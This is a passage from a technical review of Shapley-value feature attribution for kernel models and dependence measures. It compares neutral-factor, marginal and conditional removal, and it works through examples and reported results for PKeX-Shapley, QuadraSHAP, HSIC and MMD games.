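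The variances of the scores are also harder to compute than their means. PKeX-Shapley accepts any product kernel but computes only the means. The PKeX-Shapley paper explains that a related method computes the means, variances and covariances exactly in polynomial time for Gaussian processes whose kernels have an ANOVA decomposition. These kernels are more restrictive and often harder to train.

### Removing a factor from the kernel

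PKeX-Shapley takes the neutral-factor removal already described for HSIC and MMD and applies it to the model's prediction, setting each absent feature's similarity to 1:

v(S, x) = Σ_i α_i Π_j k_j(x_j, x_ij), with the product over the features j in S

Here x_ij is the value of feature j in training input i. The calculation uses only the trained model and the input, so there is no need to know how the features vary or to choose background data. With all features present, the coalition value is f(x). With none present, every product is 1 and the value is the sum of the coefficients. The scores therefore sum to

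f(x) − Σ_i α_i

When feature j joins the group S, it multiplies each training input's product by its own similarity, so its marginal contribution is

Σ_i α_i [ k_j(x_j, x_ij) − 1 ] k_S(x, x_i)

A Gaussian similarity is never more than 1, so the expression in square brackets is zero or negative. A training input with a positive coefficient can therefore only lower a feature's score, and one with a negative coefficient can only raise it.

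A model with one training input, two features and a coefficient of 1 illustrates the effect. Suppose x has a similarity of 0.5 to the training input on the first feature and 0.8 on the second. The prediction is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. For marginal removal, suppose that the background features are independent and that each has an average similarity of 0.5 to the training input.

| Removal | Neither present | First present | Second present | Both present | First score | Second score |
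|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral factor | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.45 | −0.15 |
| Marginal | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.15 |

The second feature's score changes sign because the baseline changes. Neutral-factor removal compares its similarity of 0.8 with a perfect match, so the feature lowers the prediction. Marginal removal compares the same similarity with the average of 0.5, so the feature raises the prediction. The first feature scores zero under marginal removal because its similarity is average. The feature with the larger absolute score also changes, from the first under neutral-factor removal to the second under marginal removal.

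Both sets of scores are arithmetically correct. The neutral-factor scores account for the prediction being 0.6 below the sum of the coefficients, and the marginal-removal scores account for it being 0.15 above the average prediction.

### Computing every score in one pass

For one training input with similarities z_1, ..., z_d, the neutral-factor score of feature j is

φ_j = α (z_j − 1) × Σ_q μ(q) e_q

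Here μ(q) is the Shapley weight of a group of q features, and e_q is the sum of the products of similarities over all groups of q features that exclude j. For example, if there are three other features, with similarities a, b and c, then e_2 = ab + ac + bc.

These sums can be computed without listing the groups. Suppose that one has them for some set of features and adds another feature with similarity z. A group of q features either excludes the new feature or combines it with q − 1 of the old ones, so

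new e_q = old e_q + z × old e_(q−1)

Building the sums this way takes about d² steps for one score. Repeating the work for every feature would take about d³, so PKeX-Shapley saves the intermediate results in two tables. The first, Γ, contains the sums for the features up to each position. The second, G, works backwards from the last feature and includes the Shapley weights:

G_j(t) = G_(j+1)(t) + z_j G_(j+1)(t + 1), starting from G_(d+1)(t) = μ(t)

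The total for feature j combines the features before it with those after it:

Σ_q μ(q) e_q = Σ_t Γ_(j−1)(t) × G_(j+1)(t)

In the two-feature example, both Shapley weights are 1/2. No features come before the first feature, and the table for the second gives 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9. Multiplying this by 0.5 − 1 gives the first feature's score, −0.45.

Computing all d scores with n training inputs takes O(d²n) time. The tables also need O(d²n) memory, which is about a billion numbers for 1,000 features and 1,000 training inputs.

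The tables use only addition and multiplication, which keeps rounding errors small. Fast methods for decision trees instead evaluate a polynomial at several points and recover its coefficients. This works for trees because the degree of the polynomial is at most the tree's depth, but for product kernels the degree is one less than the number of features. The next table shows the difference between the sum of the scores and the correct total for PKeX-Shapley and two methods of this kind:

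| Features | PKeX-Shapley error | Fourier error | Chebyshev error | PKeX-Shapley seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 × 10^−12 | 2 × 10^−9 | 3 × 10^−4 | 0.003 |
| 50 | 4 × 10^−13 | 0.01 | 3 × 10^10 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1 × 10^−12 | 5 × 10^7 | 2 × 10^22 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 2 × 10^−12 | 3 × 10^183 | 4 × 10^199 | 2.65 |

The PKeX-Shapley paper also compares the exact scores with KernelSHAP-style regressions on the same game. With ten features, 200 sampled coalitions gave an error of about 0.005. With 50 features, the error was above 9 for 200 coalitions, above 1 for 10,000 and about 0.05 for 100,000.

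These figures are sums of the relative errors of all 50 features, so the average errors per feature are more than 18%, more than 2% and about 0.1%. The paper concludes that sampling is unreliable in high dimensions, but sampling 10,000 coalitions may therefore be accurate enough for many purposes. An exact method is still preferable when it is also faster.

A further test used three artificial datasets with 50 features, of which only 17 affected the outcome. PKeX-Shapley identified those 17 about as well as the competing methods or better. It took just over two seconds per input, while the sampling methods, using 500 coalitions, took about 30. The competing methods used different games, so the test doesn't show whether PKeX-Shapley's accuracy came from the exact calculation or from neutral-factor removal.

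### From a sum over coalitions to an integral

Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, found a faster calculation for product games, in which the value of a group is the product of one factor u_j for each member. A kernel model with neutral-factor removal is a weighted sum of such games, one for each training input. In a single game, the score of feature i is

φ_i = (u_i − 1) ∫ Π_(j≠i) (1 − t + t·u_j) dt, with t running from 0 to 1

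One way to understand the formula is to imagine including each of the other features independently with probability t. Feature j then contributes a factor of u_j if included and 1 if not, which averages to 1 − t + t·u_j. Averaging over all values of t from 0 to 1 reproduces the Shapley weights. In the example, the first feature's score is −0.5 times the average of 1 − 0.2t, or −0.5 × 0.9 = −0.45.

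The function inside the integral is a polynomial of degree at most d − 1. Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard method, integrates it exactly by evaluating it at d/2 points, rounded up, but far fewer points usually give a very accurate answer. QuadraSHAP calculates in advance how many points will keep every score within a chosen error. This number depends on the number of features and on how much the factors differ between present and absent features. For kernel ridge regression with 1,000 features, the median was four points for an error of at most 10^−6, while an exact answer would need 500.

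With 1,000 features, QuadraSHAP took 0.055 seconds per input on an ordinary processor, and PKeX-Shapley took 79.4 seconds. PKeX-Shapley took only 2.65 seconds in its own tests, which used a model with 450 training inputs instead of 800. The smaller model explains only about a twofold difference between PKeX-Shapley's two times, which differ by a factor of thirty, so the size of QuadraSHAP's advantage is uncertain. The evidence that QuadraSHAP can handle larger problems is stronger. On 100 texts with 5,000 features each, it finished every explanation, with median times between 1.5 and 24 seconds for the five text collections. PKeX-Shapley finished none within its limit of 300 seconds.

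The formula also applies to other models that multiply feature effects. These include the Cox model, which predicts relative risks of events such as death, and logistic regression if one explains the odds instead of the probability. For a Cox model with 396,065 features, Mohammadi and colleagues reduced the time per explanation on a graphics processor from 311 seconds for the exact calculation to 0.36 seconds with an approximation. The approximate scores differed from the exact ones by less than 2 × 10^−7.

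QuadraSHAP handles marginal removal by replacing the neutral factor of 1 with the factor from a background input, b_j:

φ_i = (u_i − b_i) ∫ Π_(j≠i) [ (1 − t)·b_j + t·u_j ] dt

With a whole background dataset, it averages the results over the background inputs. The features in the one-point example are independent, so a shortcut is to set both b_1 and b_2 to the average similarity of 0.5. The second score is then (0.8 − 0.5) × 0.5 = 0.15, as before.

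Mohammadi and colleagues tested this version on 80 texts with 5,000 features, using 30 background texts for each collection. QuadraSHAP took a median of 0.21 to 0.68 seconds, with negligible error. KernelSHAP, with 1,000 sampled coalitions, took 3.2 to 19.7 seconds, and its typical error was 10% to 43% of the largest score in a text. The errors are a fairer comparison than the times because QuadraSHAP ran on a GPU and KernelSHAP on a CPU.

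QuadraSHAP can directly compute the RKHS-SHAP scores for marginal removal with a product kernel, so sampling coalitions is no longer necessary in that case. This doesn't work for conditional removal, because the weights on the training inputs depend on which features are present. The coalition value therefore doesn't split into one fixed factor per feature.

### The case for a background-free game

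Marginal and conditional removal require estimates from data, and the choice of background data can strongly affect the explanation. Neutral-factor removal drops a factor instead, which avoids that choice, preserves the structure of the model and gives exact scores. The PKeX-Shapley paper also argues from the meaning of the scores, pointing out that this way of removing features determines a unique decomposition of the model into effects of groups of features.

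The practical argument is weaker now that QuadraSHAP can compute marginal-removal scores quickly and accurately for a given background dataset. Like the Shapley axioms, the uniqueness argument applies only after someone has chosen how to remove features.

Neutral-factor removal still has a baseline, which is the sum of the coefficients. This is the output the model would give for an input that perfectly matched every training input at once. Such an input exists if there is only one training input, but usually not if there are several different ones. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that the neutral factor need not correspond to any reference input.

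The resulting baseline can be far from any realistic prediction. Suppose kernel ridge regression with a very narrow kernel and little regularisation is fitted to the prices of 100 dissimilar houses, each worth about $300,000. Each house's coefficient is close to its price, so the baseline, which is the sum of the coefficients, is about $30 million. The scores for one of these houses therefore sum to about −$29.7 million. These scores are correct for this game but do little to explain why the house costs more than its neighbour.

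Subtracting the average price before training largely solves the problem in this example. Support vector machines usually avoid it too, because their standard training method makes the coefficients sum to zero. The scores then sum to the prediction minus the model's constant term, which is easier to interpret.

The neutral value of 1 is also partly a convention. In the one-point example, doubling the first feature's similarity and halving the second's leaves the predictions unchanged for every input, but the similarities at x become 1 and 0.4, and the neutral-factor scores change from −0.45 and −0.15 to 0 and −0.6. The marginal-removal scores stay at 0 and 0.15 because the background similarities change in the same proportion. Scaling every kernel so that identical values have a similarity of 1, as they do in the Gaussian kernel, removes this ambiguity, but the scores then depend on that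 scaling rule.

Neutral-factor scores are therefore most useful for examining how mismatches with the training inputs affect a kernel model's output. Explaining why a prediction is higher or lower than usual requires a definition of "usual", which a background dataset provides explicitly.

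## Do the scores describe the data, the model or its errors?

A dependence measure such as HSIC compares the features with some other quantity, which doesn't have to be the recorded outcome. It can also be the model's prediction or its error. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2020), in *Explaining the data or explaining a model?*, use all three. In each case, the coalition value is the strength of the dependence between the features in S and the chosen quantity:

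- Attributed dependence on labels uses the recorded outcomes Y, also called labels. It describes the data and needs no model.
- Attributed dependence on predictions uses f(X). It describes how the model's output varies with the features.
- Attributed dependence on residuals uses the errors, Y − f(X). It describes which features go with the model's mistakes.

Comparing these scores can reveal faults in a model. If the labels depend on a feature but the predictions do not, the model has not captured that relationship. If the residuals depend on a feature, the model has not fitted some pattern in the data, which suggests that the model has the wrong form.

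Both comparisons can mislead. In the earlier example where Y is normal with mean X and variance Z², the best possible prediction is X, but the residuals of a model that outputs X still depend on Z, because Z controls their spread. Noise also weakens the labels' dependence on the features, so a correct model can seem to rely too heavily on a feature. If Y is X plus noise, where X and the noise are normal with the same variance, and the model outputs X, the distance correlation with X is 1 for the predictions but only 0.66 for the labels.

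### Distance correlation

The distance correlation, which Fryer and colleagues use in most of their examples, measures whether cases with very different features also have very different outcomes. To calculate it, one lists the distance between every pair of cases, once for the features in S and once for the outcomes. One then centres each table by subtracting the row and column averages from every entry and adding back the overall average. Averaging the products of matching entries gives the squared distance covariance, V²(X_S, Y). The distance correlation R follows from

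R² = V²(X_S, Y) / √( V²(X_S, X_S) · V²(Y, Y) )

With unlimited data, R is zero only if X_S and Y are independent. It reaches 1 only for a linear relationship, so it tends to be lower for curved ones.

R also depends on the units. Measuring income in pounds instead of thousands of pounds can make income dominate the distances. The affine-invariant distance correlation avoids this by first transforming the features so that each has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. The third measure Fryer and colleagues try is HSIC with a Gaussian kernel.

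### Dependence that simpler scores miss

In the first simulation, Y is a weighted sum of the squares of several features, each uniform between −1 and 1. A value and its negative have the same effect on Y, so no feature is correlated with Y. A linear regression on one influential feature explained only 0.4% of the variance in Y, even though the dependence was strong. Distance correlation and HSIC can detect such dependence.

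Measuring one feature at a time also fails in the XOR case, where Y is 1 when exactly one of two fair bits is 1. Fryer and colleagues compared several methods on 10,000 cases:

| Method | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values of distance correlation | 0.265 | 0.265 |
| Shapley values of HSIC | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| SHAP | 3.19 | 3.19 |
| Dependence of Y on each feature alone | 0 | 0 |
| XGBoost's built-in importance | 1 | 0 |

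XGBoost, a program that builds models from many decision trees, predicted Y perfectly, but its built-in importance score gave all the credit to one feature. This score measures how much each split in a tree improves the predictions. In XOR, the first split doesn't improve them, so the feature used for the second split gets all the credit. Shapley values average over both orders of the two features.

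The features determine Y exactly, but the two distance-correlation scores sum to 0.53 because the relationship isn't linear. Although the paper defines the coalition value as R², these results match R.

### Finding a model's mistakes

Another simulation tests the diagnostic use of the scores with

Y = X1 + X2 + 5·X3·X4·X5 + noise

The first three features are normal with variance 1, and X4 and X5 are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. X3 matters only when X4 and X5 are both 1, which happens a quarter of the time. Fryer and colleagues fitted a linear model, which can capture only the average effect of X3. With enough data, such a model outputs X1 + X2 + 1.25·X3 and does not use X4 or X5.

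The problem was visible in the scores. X4 and X5 scored significantly lower for the predictions than for the labels, and the residual scores of X3, X4 and X5 were positive. The residual scores of X1 and X2 were negative, because adding an unrelated feature to a group can lower the group's distance correlation. After the researchers added the missing product to the model, no significant differences remained.

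They also concluded that the linear model overestimated the importance of X3, which had a higher score for the predictions than for the labels. This conclusion depends on the measure. If one divides the explained variance instead, X3 gets about 44% for both the labels and the predictions, while X4 and X5 each get 16% for the labels and zero for the predictions. Distance correlation is higher for linear relationships, which probably explains part of the difference for X3.

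The scores can also show that a model has become outdated. Fryer and colleagues trained XGBoost on 50 features, then gradually raised the true coefficient of X3 from 1 to 2 and lowered that of X4 from 1 to 0. The label score rose for X3 and fell for X4, and both had clearly higher residual scores than X1 and X2, whose coefficients hadn't changed. X3 had a higher residual score than X4. The researchers took this as a sign that the change in X3 had the larger impact, but both coefficients changed by the same amount, so the difference probably came from errors XGBoost was already making.

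SAGE scores moved in the same direction as the label scores. The published version of the paper, *Model independent feature attributions* (2021), warns that this can make the model seem to use X3 better as its predictions get worse. For a linear model with the original coefficients, the SAGE score of X3 under squared error would rise from 4 to 12, because leaving X3 out adds more error when its true effect is larger. But the outdated coefficient would also add 4 to the model's error.

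The final example uses a US medical survey of 14,407 adults, 4,785 of whom died between 1971 and 1992. Fryer and colleagues trained XGBoost on equal numbers of men and women, using 16 features to predict the relative risk of death. They then scored age, systolic blood pressure and physical activity on test sets of 1,686 men, 3,547 women and a balanced group of 3,372 people.

Among women, the predictions depended less on blood pressure than the labels did, and the residuals depended on it more than they did in the other two groups. The model may therefore represent the effect of blood pressure less well for women, even though half of its training data came from women.

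Age had the highest residual score in all three groups, and the predictions depended on it more than the labels did. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because time of death is very noisy. The residuals are also hard to interpret, since the model predicts relative risk and the labels are times. Fryer and colleagues present the analysis only as a proof of concept.

### The dispute over removal

None of these three scores requires running the model on incomplete inputs. Explaining a single prediction does require this, and researchers disagree about whether to remove features marginally or conditionally.

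The earlier example of a fair bit X1 and its exact copy X2, with a model that outputs x1, shows why the choice matters. At the input (1,1), the coalition values behind the two sets of scores are:

| Removal | Nothing known | X1 known | X2 known | Both known | Score of X1 | Score of X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

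The rows differ only when X2 alone is known, because only conditional removal uses X2 to infer X1.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use this example to defend marginal removal. They distinguish a feature of the world, such as a person's income, from the number entered into a program. Changing a person's income may change other things about them, but one can change a single input to the program without changing the others. The inputs are the only causes of the output that matter here, so the average effect of setting the inputs in S to x_S is the marginal coalition value, whatever the causal relations in the world. Changing the input x2 does not affect the output, so X2 should score zero.

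Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on linear models, taking a feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean as the correct score. Marginal removal came closer to these scores than conditional removal. However, this formula is the marginal score for a linear model, so using it as the correct score already assumes that marginal removal is right.

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object that marginal removal evaluates the model on unrealistic inputs, where its behaviour may be arbitrary. Suppose a second model also outputs x1, except at (1,0), where it outputs 11. The two models agree on every input that can occur, but the second model's marginal scores at (1,1) are 3 for X1 and −2.5 for X2. Conditional removal still gives each feature 0.25.

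Marginal removal can also hide a model's dependence on a sensitive feature. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions in 98.5% of cases, but its global marginal score for sex was zero. The conditional scores were similar for both networks.

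Another test used synthetic data with 20 features that normally agree, plus a few outliers in which the first five features disagreed with the rest. A detector found every outlier, so a correct explanation should give those five features the highest scores. Explanations based on marginal removal failed to do so a quarter of the time with the least noise and two-thirds of the time with the most. Those based on conditional removal failed much less often, but they used the exact distribution of the features, which is usually unknown.

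Estimating conditional averages from data can produce very misleading scores. Sundararajan and Najmi consider averaging the predictions for cases that exactly match the known features. If every value in the input occurs only once in the data, then once any one feature is known, the input itself is the only match. All features then get the same score, whatever the model does. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* adds that someone can manipulate the scores from either kind of removal by changing the model where data are scarce.

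### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between marginal and conditional removal depends on the purpose. Marginal removal is true to the model because it credits only the inputs that the model uses, while conditional removal also credits features that carry the same information as those inputs, which makes it true to the data.

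Their example of the first purpose is a loan applicant who wants to know what to change. They fitted a logistic regression to data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and replaced each applicant's highest-scoring features with average values. The predicted log odds of default fell much more with marginal scores than with conditional ones. This again follows from the formula, since a feature's marginal score in a linear model is the amount by which the replacement lowers the prediction. The experiment changed only the model's inputs, whereas a real applicant who earns more may also borrow less. Predicting the combined effect requires causal knowledge, which *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) incorporates into the scores.

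For the second purpose, they used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso model, which tends to choose one of several correlated genes and ignore the others. Conditional scores identified more of the 40 genes than marginal scores. Marginal scores worked about as well as conditional scores when they switched to an Elastic Net, a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

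Frye and colleagues provide further evidence that conditional scores describe the data. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of ten yes-or-no features from a survey of drug use. The average gain in accuracy from adding a feature agreed with that feature's conditional score in a single model trained on all ten.

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), two of whom had earlier made the causal argument, propose a compromise in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*. They keep marginal removal but restrict it to realistic inputs. When the features are identical, the only realistic input with X2 = 1 is (1,1), so X2 gets half the credit again. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) instead splits the conditional score into a part due to the model and a part due to dependence between features.

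Recent releases of widely used software such as TreeSHAP use marginal removal by default, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). The choice may matter less to users than the dispute suggests. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested eight kinds of Shapley score, including marginal and conditional ones, in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people, some of them professional fraud analysts. None made the reviewers' decisions more accurate, but the explanations made reviewers more confident. Such scores are also limited in what they can reveal about a complex model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, prove that if a user knows only that a model is a decision tree, the SHAP scores for one prediction don't narrow the possible models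 to a less complex set. They do if the user also knows that the tree has few levels.

### Consequences for entropy and kernel games

The averaged-entropy game replaces the model's output with its entropy, so it requires the same choice between marginal and conditional removal. Suppose X1 and X2 are identical, and the model is certain of the outcome when x1 = 0 but gives each of two outcomes a 50% probability when x1 = 1. Its entropy is x1 bits, so the table for the two identical features applies unchanged. At (1,1), the entropy is half a bit above average. Marginal removal attributes all of this difference to X1, while conditional removal splits it equally between X1 and X2.

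The information-gain and divergence games require conditional removal, so if Y equals the shared bit, they split the credit equally between X1 and X2. Using marginal averages in the same formulas gives 1 bit to X1 and 0 to X2. These scores no longer measure how informative a feature is about Y, because X2 gets 0 even though it alone determines Y.

The mutual-information and MMD games between features and labels don't involve a model, so they divide the credit equally between identical features. The HSIC game also divides it equally if it uses the same kernel for both features.

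Replacing the labels with predictions doesn't change this. Predictions that equal X1 also equal X2, so attributed dependence on predictions gives half the credit to a feature the model doesn't use. To find out which inputs the model uses, one can draw the features independently, run the model on them and apply the MMD game to its outputs. X2 then scores zero, but half of the inputs are combinations that never occur in the data, which brings back the problem Frye and colleagues describe.

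## Does an irrelevant feature score zero, and does zero mean irrelevant?

A feature that copies another can receive half the credit for an outcome, even though removing it loses no information. Whether that is a mistake depends on what "irrelevant" means. A noise feature is independent of the outcome and all the other features taken together. A redundant feature may be related to the outcome, but it adds no information about it given all the other features. Noise features are always redundant, but a copy is redundant without being noise.

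A Shapley value is an average of marginal contributions, so the place to start is with what a single contribution of zero means.

### Zero contributions in information games

If Y is independent of feature j given the features in S, learning j doesn't change the prediction, so its contribution to S is zero at every input in both the information-gain and the divergence game. Watson and colleagues prove the converse, that if the contribution is zero at every input, Y is conditionally independent of j given X_S. This holds because the contributions in both games average to I(Y; X_j | X_S), which is zero only under conditional independence.

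In the ordinary prediction game, conditional independence still implies a zero contribution, but the converse doesn't hold. For example, when Y is normal with mean X and variance Z², Z never contributes anything.

The theorem doesn't cover the averaged-entropy game, and both directions fail for that game in the noisy switch. X1 contributes zero to every group at every input, although it determines Y when X2 = 0. X2 is independent of Y when nothing else is known, but it changes the averaged entropy by half a bit when it joins the empty group.

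At a single input, a weaker condition called context-specific independence is enough for a zero contribution. For example, if Y is 1 whenever X or Z is 1, learning X adds nothing once Z = 1 is known, although it would matter if Z were 0. This makes one contribution zero, but the feature's score can still be nonzero. In the noisy switch at (1,1), X1 adds nothing to the group containing X2 but does add something to the empty group, so its information-gain score is 0.094.

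A contribution can also be zero at one input because opposite effects cancel. In an example from Watson and colleagues, X and Z are independent fair bits, and the chance that Y = 1 is 0.3 + 0.4X − 0.2Z. At the input (1,1), the full prediction is 50%. Learning X = 1 first moves the chance from 40% to 60%. In the divergence game, the contribution is

0.5 log(0.6/0.4) + 0.5 log(0.4/0.6) = 0

The information-gain contribution is also zero, because chances of 40% and 60% have the same entropy. X clearly matters here, and it scores 0.063 bits in the divergence game and −0.059 bits in the information-gain game. Both scores come entirely from adding X to Z.

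Watson and colleagues prove that such exact cancellations have measure zero, so they would almost never occur with randomly chosen probabilities. Their proof replaces the log ratios with differences in probability and wrongly assumes that the two sums are zero in the same cases. If the full prediction is 50% and learning a feature moves the belief from 50% to 60%, the differences cancel but the log ratios don't. The conclusion still holds, because the sum of log ratios is an analytic function of the probabilities, and such a function is zero only on a set of measure zero unless it is zero everywhere. Near cancellations are a bigger practical concern, because nobody can distinguish them from true zeros with limited data.

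### Zero contributions in the MMD game

The MMD game is global, so effects at different inputs can't cancel. Let μ_S be the mean embedding of P(Y | X_S), and μ that of P(Y). The coalition value is

v(S) = E‖μ_S − μ‖² = E‖μ_S‖² − ‖μ‖²

When j joins S, its contribution is therefore E‖μ_Sj‖² − E‖μ_S‖², where μ_Sj is the embedding given both X_S and X_j. Averaging μ_Sj over the values of X_j that go with a given X_S gives back μ_S. The average inner product of μ_Sj and μ_S is thus E‖μ_S‖², and the contribution becomes

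E‖μ_Sj − μ_S‖² = E[ MMD²( P(Y | X_S, X_j), P(Y | X_S) ) ]

With a characteristic kernel, this is zero exactly when the two predictions are the same, meaning Y is conditionally independent of X_j given X_S. A linear kernel compares only the means of the predictions, so it misses Z in the normal example. A linear kernel is enough for a yes-or-no outcome, since the mean determines the whole distribution.

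No contribution in this game is negative, so a score is zero only if every contribution is zero. A feature with a zero score therefore gives no information about Y, whichever other features are already known. The same is true of the mutual-information game. Both games also give every noise feature a score of zero. But a redundant feature scores zero only if it also adds no information to any smaller group of features, so a copy of an informative feature scores above zero.

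Huang, Deb and Sen (2020), in *Kernel Partial Correlation Coefficient*, turn the same quantity into a measure of conditional dependence. They divide the contribution by the largest value it could have:

E[ MMD²( P(Y | X_S, X_j), P(Y | X_S) ) ] / E[ MMD²( δ_Y, P(Y | X_S) ) ]

Here δ_Y is the distribution that puts all its probability on the observed outcome. The result is 0 under conditional independence and 1 if X_S and X_j together determine Y. With a linear kernel and jointly normal variables, it equals the square of the ordinary partial correlation.

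In the noisy switch, the coefficient is 1/4 for X1 alone and 1/3 for X2 given X1. In the opposite order, it is 0 for X2 alone and 1/2 for X1 given X2. The two orders have different totals, so these coefficients can't be the marginal contributions of any game. They are useful for judging a single step, such as whether X2 is worth measuring when X1 is already available.

### Why HSIC is different

The HSIC game measures how strongly X_S and Y depend on each other, not how much one can still learn about Y. If the features are independent and have centred kernels that can represent any function of each feature, a feature's contribution is zero exactly when it is conditionally independent of Y. If the features are correlated, a conditionally independent feature can have a nonzero contribution, and a feature with zero contribution can still be conditionally dependent on Y.

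Suppose Y, X1 and X2 are all the same fair bit, and the kernel factors are 1 + c·s·s', as in Da Veiga's construction, where s is 1 or −1. X1 alone has a coalition value of c/2. Adding X2 doubles the measured dependence to c, even though X2 is a copy of X1 and can't add any information.

The next example shows the opposite failure. X1 and X2 are fair bits that agree in three quarters of cases:

| X1 | X2 | Share of cases | Chance that Y = 1 |
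|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 37.5% | 60% |
| 1 | 0 | 12.5% | 80% |
| 0 | 1 | 12.5% | 20% |
| 0 | 0 | 37.5% | 40% |

For a fixed X1, the probability that Y = 1 is 20 percentage points lower when X2 is 1 than when it is 0. On its own, X2 gives no information about Y, because its direct effect exactly offsets its association with Y through X1. The product s1·s2 is also uncorrelated with Y. X2 enters the HSIC kernel only on its own and through this product, so it scores exactly zero for any c. In the MMD game, X2 gets 12.5% of the total.

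A zero HSIC score is therefore weak evidence for dropping a feature that is correlated with others.

### Dividing an MMD or HSIC statistic

Neutral-factor removal leads to another kind of kernel game. *Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* applies it to two statistics as well as to predictions. One is the squared MMD between two datasets, such as this year's customers and last year's, with the variables as players. The value of a group S is the squared MMD computed with only the kernel factors in S:

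v(S) = average k_S within the first sample + average k_S within the second − 2 × average k_S across them

The other statistic is the HSIC between the features and an outcome. For n cases, its usual estimate is

v(S) = trace( K_S H L H ) / (n − 1)²

K_S contains the similarity of each pair of cases on the features in S, L contains the similarity of each pair's outcomes, and multiplying by H subtracts averages.

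Both statistics are linear in the kernel, so the method for kernel predictions carries over. For each pair of points, one calculates

γ_j(x, x') = [ k_j(x_j, x_j') − 1 ] × Σ_q μ(q) e_q

where μ(q) and e_q are the same Shapley weights and sums of products as for predictions. Putting γ_j in place of the kernel in either statistic gives the score of feature j. The result is exact for the sample, but the work grows with the square of the sample size because it covers every pair.

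The main MMD experiment uses two datasets with 20 variables. The first ten variables have the same multivariate normal distribution in both. The last ten have the same mean in both, but are normal in one dataset and follow a heavier-tailed Student's t-distribution in the other. The changed variables had positive scores, as hoped, but the unchanged ones had consistently negative scores.

The paper says this fits intuition because unchanged variables should not add to the difference. That explains why their scores aren't positive, but not why they are negative rather than zero.

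### Noise features with negative scores

The negative scores come from the kernel. Suppose that variable j is independent of the other variables and has the same distribution in both datasets. Let m be the average similarity of two independent draws of j. Each of the three averages in the squared MMD then gets multiplied by m when j joins a group, so

v(S with j added) = m × v(S)

The same holds for HSIC if feature j is independent of the outcome and the other features together. A Gaussian similarity is below 1 unless two values are identical, so m is below 1 for any feature that isn't constant. Adding j therefore shrinks every positive coalition value, so j gets a negative score.

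For a fair bit with a similarity of 1 for equal values and 0.5 for different ones, the mean similarity m is 0.75. Suppose X1 is related to the outcome and has an HSIC of h on its own, while X2 is a noise bit. Together they have a value of 0.75h. X2 contributes nothing if added before X1 and −0.25h if added after it, so its score is the average, −0.125h, and X1 scores 0.875h. With ten noise bits instead of one, the total falls to 0.056h, X1 scores 0.348h and each noise bit scores −0.029h.

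These scores are right about the statistic. Adding noise variables does make two datasets look more alike to a Gaussian kernel. But the scores are a poor guide to which variables differ, or which features matter, because a relevant feature can score below zero too. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits with the same kernel, and let the chance that Y = 1 be

0.5 + 0.35·s1 + 0.1·s2

X2 changes this chance by 20 percentage points, yet its HSIC score is −0.003, compared with 0.053 for X1. X2 would score exactly zero if its effect were about 38% as large as X1's. So an uncentred kernel gives noise features nonzero scores and can give a score of zero to a feature that has a substantial effect.

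Centred kernels solve the problem for noise features. In Da Veiga's construction, each factor is 1 plus a kernel that averages to zero, so m is 1 and adding a noise feature doesn't change any coalition value. Dividing the kernel for the fair bit above by its average similarity has the same effect, turning 0.75 + 0.25·s·s' into 1 + s·s'/3. For the MMD between two datasets, one could centre each kernel on the combined data. An unchanged independent variable would then score zero, and no variable could score below zero.

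The paper doesn't discuss centring the feature kernels or link the negative scores to average similarity, but its other experiments are consistent with this explanation. When all 20 variables had the same distribution in both datasets, their scores were all similar and close to zero, as they should be if each variable multiplies a near-zero discrepancy.

The paper also compared men and women in a diabetes dataset of 442 people. Two blood measurements had the highest scores, and their distributions visibly differed between the sexes. Body mass index and another blood measurement scored close to zero, which the paper interprets as no contribution to the difference. With uncentred kernels, a score near zero could also mean that a real difference happened to offset the shrinkage.

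The paper also used HSIC scores to select features, training a Gaussian process on the top 20% of features in each of seven datasets. Its figures are more mixed than the consistently strong results it reports. The HSIC scores did best or tied for best among six selection methods on four datasets, but on one of those four the average percentage error was 100%, which a model can achieve by always predicting zero. The clearest success was on the Parkinson's dataset, where the error was 12.5%, compared with 21.4% for the next best methods. On the "sml" dataset, the error was 99.9%, compared with 19.6% for features chosen by mutual information.

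### Credit for redundant features

Centring doesn't change how redundant features score. In Owen and Prieur's example, Y = X1 and X2 has a correlation of ρ with X1. The Shapley effect of X2 is still ρ²/2. Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, note that researchers call this "Shapley's joke". It is an obstacle for an engineer who wants to know which inputs a simulation can do without.

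Their alternative keeps the coalition values but changes how often each order counts. It starts from the loss caused by removing a group A:

w(A) = v(all features) − v(all features except A)

Shapley values are the same whether one divides v or w. Proportional marginal effects (PME) divide w but give each order a probability proportional to

1 / [ w(first feature) × w(first two) × ... × w(all) ]

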